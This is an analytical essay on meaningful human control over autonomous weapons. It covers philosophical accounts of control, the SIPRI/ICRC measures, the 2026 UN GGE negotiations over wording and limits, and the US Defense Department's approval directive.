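The radar-hunting munition from the earlier comparison of definitions illustrates the tracking condition. Its commander wants to destroy an enemy radar that stands well away from civilians, but the munition responds only to the radar's signal. If the enemy moved the radar into a hospital courtyard, the munition would stay on course even though the commander's reasons had changed. On its own, then, it does not track the reasons that matter. A crew that could see the courtyard over the data link and recall the munition in time might make up for this, because the condition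 applies to the people and the machine together.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold that person responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when the weapon strikes. Similarly, a drunk driver is too impaired to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

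It matters that the same person meets both parts of the tracing condition. In one of the paper's cases, the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses well but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Everyone has acted in good faith, but no one both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it.

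Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account falls between two others. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, holds that a human must decide close to the time of each attack. Mark Roorda argues that existing NATO targeting procedures can provide enough control without an operator at that stage, if commanders follow them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can operate at a distance, but deny that procedures guarantee it. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including the presence of civilians, the staff's ability to deactivate the weapon at once, the risk that an enemy could take over its software, and the training of its operators. A rule can make the general responsible for considering all this without providing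 the knowledge needed to do it.

An attack can meet both conditions for control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, in order to gain an advantage, meets both conditions and is guilty because he had control. The account also does not set a precise threshold. Tracking requires a "sufficient" response to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people, and the authors accept that people who agree on this condition may disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

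### Three means of control

Armies need something more concrete, which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) tried to provide in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. This joint SIPRI and ICRC project drew on a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm, where experts applied different controls to fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The report requires the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular place where it will operate, and to exercise judgement and intent in each attack. It then groups the available measures into three kinds.

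*Limits on the weapon* restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with how much explosive force. Examples include a narrow target profile and a mechanism that makes the weapon return or destroy itself if it leaves its area.

*Limits on the environment* keep civilians and their property away from the weapon. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone. On land, an army can put up fences and warning signs or broadcast warnings.

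*Human supervision* lets people watch the weapon and stop it. They need current information about the situation and time to act. The delay between a user's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the communications link.

These measures can partly replace one another. A ship's crew cannot judge each shot against a salvo of missiles, so it needs a strict target profile and an airspace clear of civilian aircraft. A weapon that must work among changing traffic needs closer supervision. But an enemy can jam the link that supervision depends on, so a careful planner also sets limits that hold when nobody can reach the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues found no combination that suits every case. They also insist that controls built in during design cannot replace a judgement about the particular attack, because designers cannot know the surroundings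 in advance.

Supervision is the most expensive of the three. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads, such as cameras or weapons. The last person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, while fifty such drones would need 101. An army that buys drones to save personnel is unlikely to staff them at that rate, so control would have to depend more on the other two kinds of limit.

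Supervision can also exist in name only. Daniele Amoroso, an Italian legal scholar, and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. The user may deliberate about every target before attacking, choose from a list that the machine supplies, approve a target that the machine has selected, or merely keep a veto while the machine attacks. Boulanin and colleagues add that a system that relies on human choice or approval may in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if users only rubber-stamp the machine's choices. Finding out how often users do this requires experiments and combat records.

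### What the limits do to the number of errors

A simple calculation shows how much the limits can achieve. Suppose an army sends a weapon to find and destroy military lorries in an area that also contains civilian vehicles. If the software examines every civilian vehicle once, then

**expected misidentifications = area × civilian objects per square kilometre × error rate**

The error rate is the share of civilian objects that the software wrongly treats as targets. In an illustrative case, the software searches 20 square kilometres, each containing 30 civilian objects, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. It examines 600 civilian objects and makes, on average, 3 mistakes. If the army reduces the area to 2 square kilometres, the expected number falls to 0.3, or about three mistakes in ten missions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a mission falls from about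 95 per cent to about 26 per cent.

A smaller area limits where the weapon can operate. A narrower target profile may lower the error rate, though it may also make the weapon miss more real targets. Clearing civilians from the area lowers their density. A supervisor who stops four out of five mistakes reduces the expected number from 3 to 0.6, while one who approves everything leaves it at 3.

Capping the number of engagements limits how many wrong objects a weapon can hit, but it does not make each strike more likely to be correct. Suppose the larger area also contains two enemy lorries, the software recognises each of them nine times out of ten, and the weapon can strike only once. If it comes across the vehicles in random order and strikes the first match, it will hit a civilian vehicle more often than not, because it could misidentify any of 600 civilian vehicles and there are only two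 lorries to find.

The model's most serious omission is that errors are often correlated. Software that has learned to look for snow will make the same mistake about every vehicle in the snow, and so will every copy of it. In an extreme case, the software might work perfectly on 199 missions out of 200 and treat all 600 civilian vehicles as targets on the remaining one. The average would still be 3 errors per mission, but all the harm would occur in one mission. A cap on engagements is much more valuable in this case, because it limits the worst outcome. A supervisor would also be more likely to notice the problem, if the weapon struck slowly enough.

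The formula also assumes that the vehicles stay where they are, but new ones arrive during a long mission. It counts an empty van and a full bus as one error each. It does not account for an enemy who disguises lorries as ambulances, or for soldiers who surrender after the weapon has correctly identified them. The error rate usually comes from tests, and conditions may be different where the army uses the weapon.

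### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has proposed a treaty that would turn similar limits into law. The proposal, which dates from 12 May 2021 according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly regulate all others.

A weapon counts as unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently foresee its effects. A clear example is a weapon that goes on learning after activation and changes how it selects targets, because its user cannot be reasonably certain of its effects and so cannot limit them as the law requires. Boulanin and colleagues accept that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree and that engineers cannot foresee its behaviour in all situations. Whether a weapon counts as unpredictable therefore depends mostly on how much foresight is sufficient, and states would need an agreed way to test for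 that.

The ban on weapons that target people avoids that problem because it depends on the type of target. It is justified in practice because people can surrender or take up arms in seconds, and limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough to handle such changes. A human would have to supervise closely or approve each attack, and a weapon that needed approval for each attack would no longer be autonomous.

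For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's 2026 working paper proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of operation. It would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

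The condition about civilians is the most demanding of these. Read literally, it would stop an army from using an automatic gun to shoot down rockets over an inhabited town, even though the gun would be protecting the inhabitants. A treaty could exempt uninhabited targets such as rockets, but supporters of the proposal would have to add that exemption. The condition is easier to defend for ground attack, because the formula above gives zero when no civilian objects are present.

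When the CCW conference of November 2026 failed to produce a negotiating mandate, the ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules. In early December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

### Legal judgement, and whether machines err less

Supporters of human control often begin with the rule of proportionality, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Boulanin and colleagues argue that nobody can quantify the relation between them, but an autonomous weapon has only numbers to work with. Article 36 argued more broadly that the law develops through people's disagreements and decisions about what its rules require, so handing those decisions to machines would change the nature of the law.

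The British doctrine note of 2011 expressed the opposing view, that proportionality is a difficult problem for software but that better software may solve it. Some lawyers at the Stockholm workshop similarly regarded technology as the only limit on autonomy. Other supporters of autonomous weapons add that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and that, because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. If he is right, insisting on human decisions could lead to more civilian deaths.

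This is the most serious objection to human control, and it would be unwise to answer it by pointing to what machines cannot do. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots could not yet distinguish civilians from people apparently involved in armed resistance. Image recognition has improved greatly since, and for some targets, such as incoming missiles, machines have long been better than people.

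People can control a weapon without recognising its targets themselves. If software identifies tanks more accurately than a gunner, a commander can rely on it for that and still decide where to send the weapon, for how long, and whether the target is worth the risk to people nearby. The fair comparison is therefore between a machine alone and a machine that people limit and supervise. Error rates alone are also a poor guide to the worst case. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets, whereas a frightened soldier usually makes one mistake at a time.

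The reply does not cover cases where the human makes the combined system worse, by reacting too late or overruling a correct identification. Someone who cares only about results should then be willing to remove the human from that step, as navies already do when missiles approach. Article 36's point about the nature of law would still count against removing the human, but civilians under fire probably care more that an attacker obeys the rules than about who or what applies them.

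### Who answers for a mistake

An autonomous weapon might destroy a school that neither its commander nor its programmer knew it would attack. Criminal law usually requires knowledge or intention, so a court might find nobody to convict. Critics call this a responsibility gap, and preventing it is one of the main purposes of the tracing condition.

A government could try to close the gap by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that this would unfairly punish people for events they could not control, and that courts would find it difficult to enforce. A more promising objection is that the gap is smaller than it looks, as their own comparison with the drunk driver shows. A commander who launches a weapon without understanding it, or sends it into a crowded town, is at fault at that moment, even if nobody could have predicted which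 building it would hit.

Any weapon can fail even when everyone has taken proper care. If an ordinary guided missile falls on a house because a fin jams, people generally call it an accident, and the state may owe compensation. Critics can reply that autonomy will make such cases more common and easier to claim. Researchers call users' tendency to shift responsibility onto the machine a "moral buffer", and a commander who feels less responsible may take less care before launch.

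The reply is a persuasive argument for training, testing, and clearly assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot.

### Dignity and the targeting of people

If machines became reliable enough, arguments about error and blame would lose much of their force, but the argument from dignity would not. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur, told a CCW meeting in April 2016 that letting machines determine when and where to use force against humans would "reduce those humans to objects". On this view, a decision to kill must come from someone who can recognise the victim as a person and can choose not to kill.

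Human Rights Watch makes the argument in legal terms, using the Martens Clause of 1899. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both. States have never agreed on how much the clause forbids by itself, so it is more useful as a reason to write a new rule than as a substitute for one.

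The obvious objection to Heyns's standard is that ordinary warfare does not meet it. An artillery crew that shells a set of coordinates does not see the people there, let alone recognise them as individuals. Having a human fire the gun does not make those people any better off, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim's dignity.

Boulanin and colleagues give the best answer, which is that a person can show mercy by deciding not to shoot even when the law would allow it. If a weapon strikes whenever its sensor data match a profile, nobody can make that decision unless a supervisor has the time and means to intervene. Programmers could program the weapon to recognise a white flag, but not every other situation in which a decent person would hold back. The artillery crew may not have this chance either, but its commander chose where and when to fire and could have decided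 otherwise.

The argument may apply to more weapons than its supporters would like. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a strict version, requiring a human to reason about every use of force, would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except those aimed at uninhabited objects such as missiles. The ICRC's less strict proposal could, within limits, allow a weapon that seeks out a warship with two hundred sailors aboard, even though no one would have decided to kill those sailors in particular.

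Defenders of that line can argue that the weapon's target profile describes a ship, not a human body, and that sailors aboard a warship know they are part of a military target. They can also point out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines but kept other mines. Those are reasonable grounds for a treaty, but they rest as much on legal status and practicality as on dignity. Someone who fully accepted the dignity argument would want a wider ban than the ICRC does.

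### The charge of vagueness

Critics have complained from the start that nobody can apply the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre warned that it might merely shift the debate to what counts as "meaningful", and might appear to settle problems that it leaves untouched. Some supporters of the requirement concede part of this. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that international agreement on human responsibility does not extend to the requirement's content, on which even those who favour it disagree.

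A vague rule can still be useful. IHL already contains terms no more precise than "meaningful human control", such as "excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions, and armies have applied them for decades with the help of manuals, training and legal advisers.

The comparison helps the phrase only up to a point. An officer applying "excessive" knows to compare civilian harm with military advantage. "Meaningful" specifies no such comparison, so two governments could apply it in good faith to the same radar-hunting munition and reach opposite results. The ICRC still used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November that urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Recent UN drafts instead use a compromise wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more exact.

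Concrete limits would answer the charge better than either wording. An inspector with access to the mission records could check whether a weapon had stayed within 2 square kilometres and thirty minutes, and whether it had attacked only radars. The drawback is that a limit that suits a munition searching for lorries near a town would be pointless for a naval gun that fires only at missiles. States could set different limits for different classes of weapon, but they would have to negotiate the numbers for each.

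## How the United Nations text of 2026 states the requirement

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE tried to agree on both a general wording and a set of concrete limits. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. Delegations held 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, by the count he gave at a UN meeting in September 2026. They adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. During the last nine months they dropped the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and some of the limits that an outsider could most easily have checked.

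Four consecutive paragraphs deal with human control. They were numbered 35 to 38 when the final session began on 31 August. Paragraph 35 concerned the law governing any use of the weapons, 36 the need for control and judgement, 37 the factors people should consider, and 38 practical measures. On 3 September the chair deleted an earlier paragraph, so all four have lower numbers in later versions.

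The UN's transcripts of the debate come from speech-recognition software and are not official records. They are more reliable for what each speaker wanted than for the speaker's exact words. For example, one transcript renders the chair's "control and human judgement" as "controlling human judgment".

### The draft of December 2025

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons complied with international law. The draft listed five measures that states should take, among others:

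1. keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
2. make sure that users can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself;
3. prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
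4. make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
5. confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft used the word "should" for these measures, which diplomats use for recommendations, and gave no figures. A government could have set a duration of six months and argued that it had complied. The draft used the stronger word "shall" for a different promise, that states would not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The only exception was for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures.

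Many states had already made a concession by accepting the phrase about judgement and control. Sweden reminded the group on 1 September that these states had spent years asking for "meaningful human control" before they settled for the "context-appropriate" version.

### Why "human" moved

By the final session, the main requirement no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph listed factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The chair then proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the UN transcript of 1 September, he said several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". Most readers would apply "human" to both nouns in the old order, but in the new order it clearly applies only to judgement.

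According to another UN transcript, Israel explained that afternoon that it objected to the old order because it thought readers would take the coupled phrase to mean continuing human control while a weapon operates. People might instead exercise their judgement earlier, it said, when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that direct human action is only one of many mechanisms through which an army controls its forces. South Korea and India also accepted the change.

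Portugal feared that the new phrase would permit control without a human in the loop. Austria found the order illogical, because a person has to judge a situation before deciding how much control it needs, and may have to do so repeatedly. Egypt, in the most detailed objection, warned that a government could treat a weapon as compliant because its technical controls worked, and reduce human judgement to an afterthought. Egypt preferred admitting that the work was unfinished to adopting a text without substance.

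The chair tried to compensate with a second sentence, under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use would comply with IHL. He called the two sentences a package. Greece, Spain and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the second sentence made human beings the ones who exercise control. Germany said the paragraphs' content mattered more than their word order.

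Germany was right as long as the second sentence stayed. A text that required only "control" could cover one computer supervising another. Once people have to exercise the control, even indirectly, the order of the nouns makes little practical difference. The condition attached to indirect control then becomes the important part, and several delegations disliked it for opposite reasons. New Zealand worried that a commander could satisfy it simply by finding that an attack would be lawful, and the ICRC agreed that compliance should not stop at the finding. The United States thought the condition demanded too much.

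### The American case

The United States had opposed the older phrase for some time. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US complaint that states understood "human control" and similar terms differently, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave even more room for interpretation. The United States wanted the GGE to spell out the existing rules of IHL and the measures that help armies follow them.

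On 1 September the American delegation agreed with Turkey, which had just said that no rule of customary international law requires human control. A practice becomes customary law only when states follow it consistently because they believe the law obliges them to, and Turkey argued that practice with these weapons is still forming. The United States therefore treats control and judgement as ways of carrying out the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, not as separate standards that a state could violate while obeying those rules.

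The delegation added that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armies have for decades built automated controls into weapons to carry out human judgements. The Phalanx gun, for example, automatically applies a speed range that the ship's crew sets, and few lawyers would call this arrangement unlawful.

The United States also rejected the condition in the chair's second sentence. In its view, IHL requires commanders to make good-faith judgements based on the information available at the time, a formula that the GGE had agreed in 2019. The United States said IHL does not require a specific determination of legal compliance, which would not always be practicable. It then asked whether the measures in paragraph 38 were options for each state to choose from or a minimum for all. It preferred a longer list of options, because states have different treaty obligations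 and implement them differently. It doubted that the clauses on self-modification and deactivation could be necessary in every case.

The claim about customary law is persuasive, but it settles less than the United States suggests. The ICRC also said it was proposing no new rule. It accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but argued that IHL does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing rules oblige them to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It therefore concluded that every measure in paragraph 38 is always required, although the details will vary.

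Both arguments start from existing law, but they differ on what a commander must do. The American reading would allow an army to send out a weapon that nobody can deactivate if other measures make the attack lawful, while the ICRC's reading would forbid it even then. Describing control as a way of implementing the law does not settle that disagreement.

The history of automated control also gives the argument only limited support. It shows that automation is not unlawful in itself, but the familiar examples are mostly defensive weapons that fire at missiles while a crew watches. Their record provides little evidence about a weapon that searches for lorries on a public road.

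### Ireland's reply

Ireland was willing to accept the new word order, and even the American point that control may be indirect. In return, its proposed paragraph 36 required people to retain the judgement necessary to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL, and the capacity to give effect to that judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

Ireland wanted to stop a single decision, made before activation, from substituting for human judgement indefinitely. The longer a weapon operates, the further its use of force is from the original judgement, and the less that judgement means. Human Rights Watch (2025) had gone further in an earlier consultation, arguing that people should exercise control at the time of an attack because proportionality depends on surroundings that change quickly, and limits become less reliable the earlier they are set.

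A rough calculation shows how quickly a judgement that an attack is lawful can go out of date. Suppose that each hour brings a 5 per cent chance of a change that would make the planned attack unlawful, such as refugees moving into the area. The chance that the judgement no longer holds is then about 2.5 per cent after half an hour, 34 per cent after eight hours and 71 per cent after a day. The 5 per cent is invented, and the true rate depends heavily on the target. It is close to zero for a warship on the open sea, so a long mission adds little risk, but it could be far higher than 5 per cent for a lorry near a town. Ireland's argument is therefore strongest for land warfare, and it supports limits on the type of target as much as limits on time.

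Singapore objected that the proposal was impossible to carry out, because no operator can intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away, and because demanding constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Ireland had already said that it did not mean constant direct control. A crew that can switch off an air-defence gun between salvos arguably retains the capacity Ireland described, even if it cannot judge each shot.

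Ireland's wording is harder to apply to a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, such as the earlier radar-hunting munition without its recall link. The crew cannot stop it if the enemy moves a radar beside a school. They may not use it if the wording requires a live means of intervening, but they may if a timer and a boundary set before launch count as giving effect to human judgement. Germany liked the proposal but suggested cutting the words "throughout the operation of the system", in case readers took them to require constant oversight. That cut would have made it much easier to justify using the munition without a link.

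Switzerland took a position between Ireland's and the chair's. It accepted that people could exercise control indirectly and before use, but insisted that the control have a practical effect on how the weapon operates. The state would have to put the technical and operational limits in place, because an assessment alone would not be enough. Austria rejected any wording that implied a one-off authorisation would be enough, and wanted the text to mention changing circumstances and reassessment. It also asked for paragraph 37 to list the presence of civilians among its factors.

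France supported the chair's text as it stood but also found promising elements in Ireland's, especially the idea that commanders must be able to act on their judgement. Czechia, which otherwise resisted new standards, added the condition that software might classify objects, but indirect control must never mean handing the legal assessment to another autonomous system.

### The limits that disappeared

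The chair's proposals in the final week differed from the December draft in several ways, and not all of the changes weakened it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Chair's proposals, 1 to 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Governing law | IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
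| Force of the measures | States "should ensure" them | A list of examples, with no state named as responsible |
| Limits on scale | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Target types, duration and area, but no number of engagements |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | No material change unless a human makes or authorises it |
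| Perimeter and kind of target | A defined perimeter and military objects only | Absent |

The limit on the number of engagements caused the most argument. The chair removed it, saying that delegations disagreed about its value and that the text already referred to the scale of the operation. Czechia pointed out that a defensive system facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times within seconds, and that one cannot tell from the count alone whether its use is lawful. Turkey said that planners could not sensibly fix a number for several weapons operating together. Italy predicted that armies would get around a limit by deploying more systems.

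Egypt replied that this was one of the few safeguards anyone could measure and verify, and Ireland said it was one of the few that restricted operations over time. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought a system able to carry out unlimited engagements could be neither lawful nor acceptable.

The case for keeping the limit was better than the case for removing it. The draft did not contain a number, and Czechia's objection would be decisive only against one fixed number for all weapons. A captain could have set a high limit for a missile-defence gun and a low one for a drone attacking vehicles. Either limit would bound the damage if the software repeatedly failed in the same way. Italy's concern is more serious, but it seems to be a reason to set a limit for the whole operation as well as for each weapon.

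The perimeter was no longer in the text by the final week, but the chair's text still limited geographical scope, so the loss matters less than it seems to. The restriction to military objects in the same clause was much more important. The ICRC asked the group to restore a version limited to military objectives by nature, because these are less likely than other targets to have become civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes.

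The clause on self-modification became stricter. New Zealand asked for the word "materially" because a change too small to be "substantial" could still affect the outcome, and the chair adopted the term. He also removed a phrase that would have applied the rule only while a weapon was active in an operational context. Turkey wanted that phrase back, arguing that a system cut off by jamming must be able to navigate, defend itself and complete its mission. Alternatively, Turkey suggested, a human could authorise use of the modified system afterwards, without having approved each change in advance. That would be reasonable for a change of route, but it would defeat the purpose of the clause if a weapon could add a new type of target and strike it before anyone had reviewed the change.

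The deletion on 3 September concerned the promise not to make or acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a third UN transcript, the chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this. Armenia also regretted that the text did not cover the transfer of such weapons or their diversion to unauthorised users.

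States disagreed over which law paragraph 35 should name. Turkey, Russia and Israel wanted to refer only to IHL, while Brazil, Portugal and others wanted "international law" in general, which would also cover human rights law. As a compromise, the United States suggested "international law applicable in armed conflict", and the chair adopted this phrase, which all the parties had already accepted in the CCW's preamble.

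### What the report adds to existing law

The group adopted the report on the evening of 4 September. Hours earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated the understandings on which it would join. It said that the text created no obligations, and that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. It also said that the word "must" in the report bound each state only as far as that state's own treaties did. Turkey, for instance, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that treaty's duty to review new weapons.

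Russia had called the chair's proposals a step in the right direction and later welcomed the report, but its view of what the law requires did not change. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute.

The report creates no new legal obligations, because a group of experts cannot bind states. Most of its firm language repeats rules that already apply. Lawyers may cite the report as evidence of how governments understand those rules, but Turkey's statement was meant to prevent that use, and the American position suggests a similar objection.

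The text adds more politically, because the governments that had kept human control out of the GGE's earlier guiding principles accepted it in 2026. As the chair summarised it, the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, explains how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. A defence ministry drafting its own rules can now work from that list, and critics can ask the ministry why it left something out. Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

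The text would do little to restrain a government that wanted to use a doubtful weapon. Suppose an army plans to release drones that hunt military lorries for three days over a populated district, with no way to recall them. It could name a target type, a duration and an area, and argue that these limits fit the circumstances. The strongest objection would be that nobody can foresee which vehicles the drones will meet over three days, and that IHL already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The December draft expressly banned using autonomous weapons in that situation, but it too referred to what IHL requires. The army's critics could have made almost the same legal argument in 2023.

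### The votes and the November decision

The report recommended that the parties endorse the agreed elements at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November and decide there by consensus how the GGE would continue its work. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and called for negotiations on a protocol.

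In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, the number of countries taking this position had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. "An instrument" need not be a treaty, so a state could vote yes while still preferring guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument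 or were open to negotiating one, which is probably a better measure of support for a treaty.

A group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions that would lead, at most, to voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol a "meaningless waste of resources".

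The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that kept Schialer's two-year timetable but dropped his commitment to a protocol. Jurist reports that the parties instructed the GGE to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The GGE is to recommend one or the other once it has a draft. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

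Thöni's description is fair in one respect, since the new mandate calls for an instrument and the previous one called only for elements of one. But the GGE still decides by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, as they blocked a treaty mandate in 2026.

### Whether a binding treaty is needed

Opponents of a treaty argue that IHL already covers every weapon, so a new instrument would either repeat the law or restrict useful systems without good reason. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that any rules must respect states' defence interests. Most governments at the November conference answered that IHL was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

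The debate of September 2026 supports the second group, though for a slightly different reason. If existing law were clear enough, the governments that rely on it should be able to agree on what it requires. The United States and the ICRC both appealed to the same rules on attacks, but the United States read them as a list of options and the ICRC as a set of minimum duties. France and Czechia said that the measures are not all necessary in every case, while Ireland and Egypt said that they must be mandatory. These governments would disagree on whether the law permits a weapon that nobody can deactivate.

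Clearer rules need not be binding, however. A detailed set of guidelines that the United States and Russia followed would probably protect more people than a treaty that neither joined. The case for a treaty also assumes that governments keep binding promises more reliably than voluntary ones, especially when they are losing a war. Its supporters also have to show that the negotiations would produce more than general principles. In September the delegations could not agree to keep even a reference to the number of engagements, although that reference left the number to each commander.

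## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

The United States has had a written procedure for approving autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The department revised it in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. Searches in early December found neither a new version nor a report of one, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public version. It names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check, but it lets them decide how much human judgment is enough.

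### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers armed systems from design to use in combat, and both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. A mine arguably meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, so excluding mines is a policy choice.

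The directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons has become more important. Software that recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon on the ordinary reading, even if the officer nearly always accepts the recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring such software under the directive, but it would also require officials to review networks whose parts change from week to week.

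The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the specific target or group of targets, and as autonomous if the weapon can select them itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they fall under an exemption. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
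- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for bases and crews because it does not require the attack to be urgent. It also appears to be new. The Department of Defense's 2012 version exempted only the supervised defence of "manned" installations and platforms, and did not cover networked defences, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects. The revision therefore loosened the rules slightly.

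A Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles from a crewed ship needs no senior approval. The radar-hunting munition compared earlier under eight definitions would need it, even with its recall link, because it searches for targets to attack rather than defending anything. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets would always need senior approval, but the directive does not ban such weapons, as the ICRC would.

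The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon. Suppose the army buys a drone whose software can find tanks by itself, but plans to use it only against tanks that an operator has marked. The drone would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. The GGE rejected this kind of purpose test for its own description. To prevent abuse, the directive says that the department's purchasing rules must require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, and that commanders need new approval to use or modify it in ways the exemption doesn't cover. In a war, however, changing one software setting might be enough to let the drone attack tanks that no operator has marked.

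### What the reviewers check

A weapon that is not exempt goes through two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. All three officials at each review must approve. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them.

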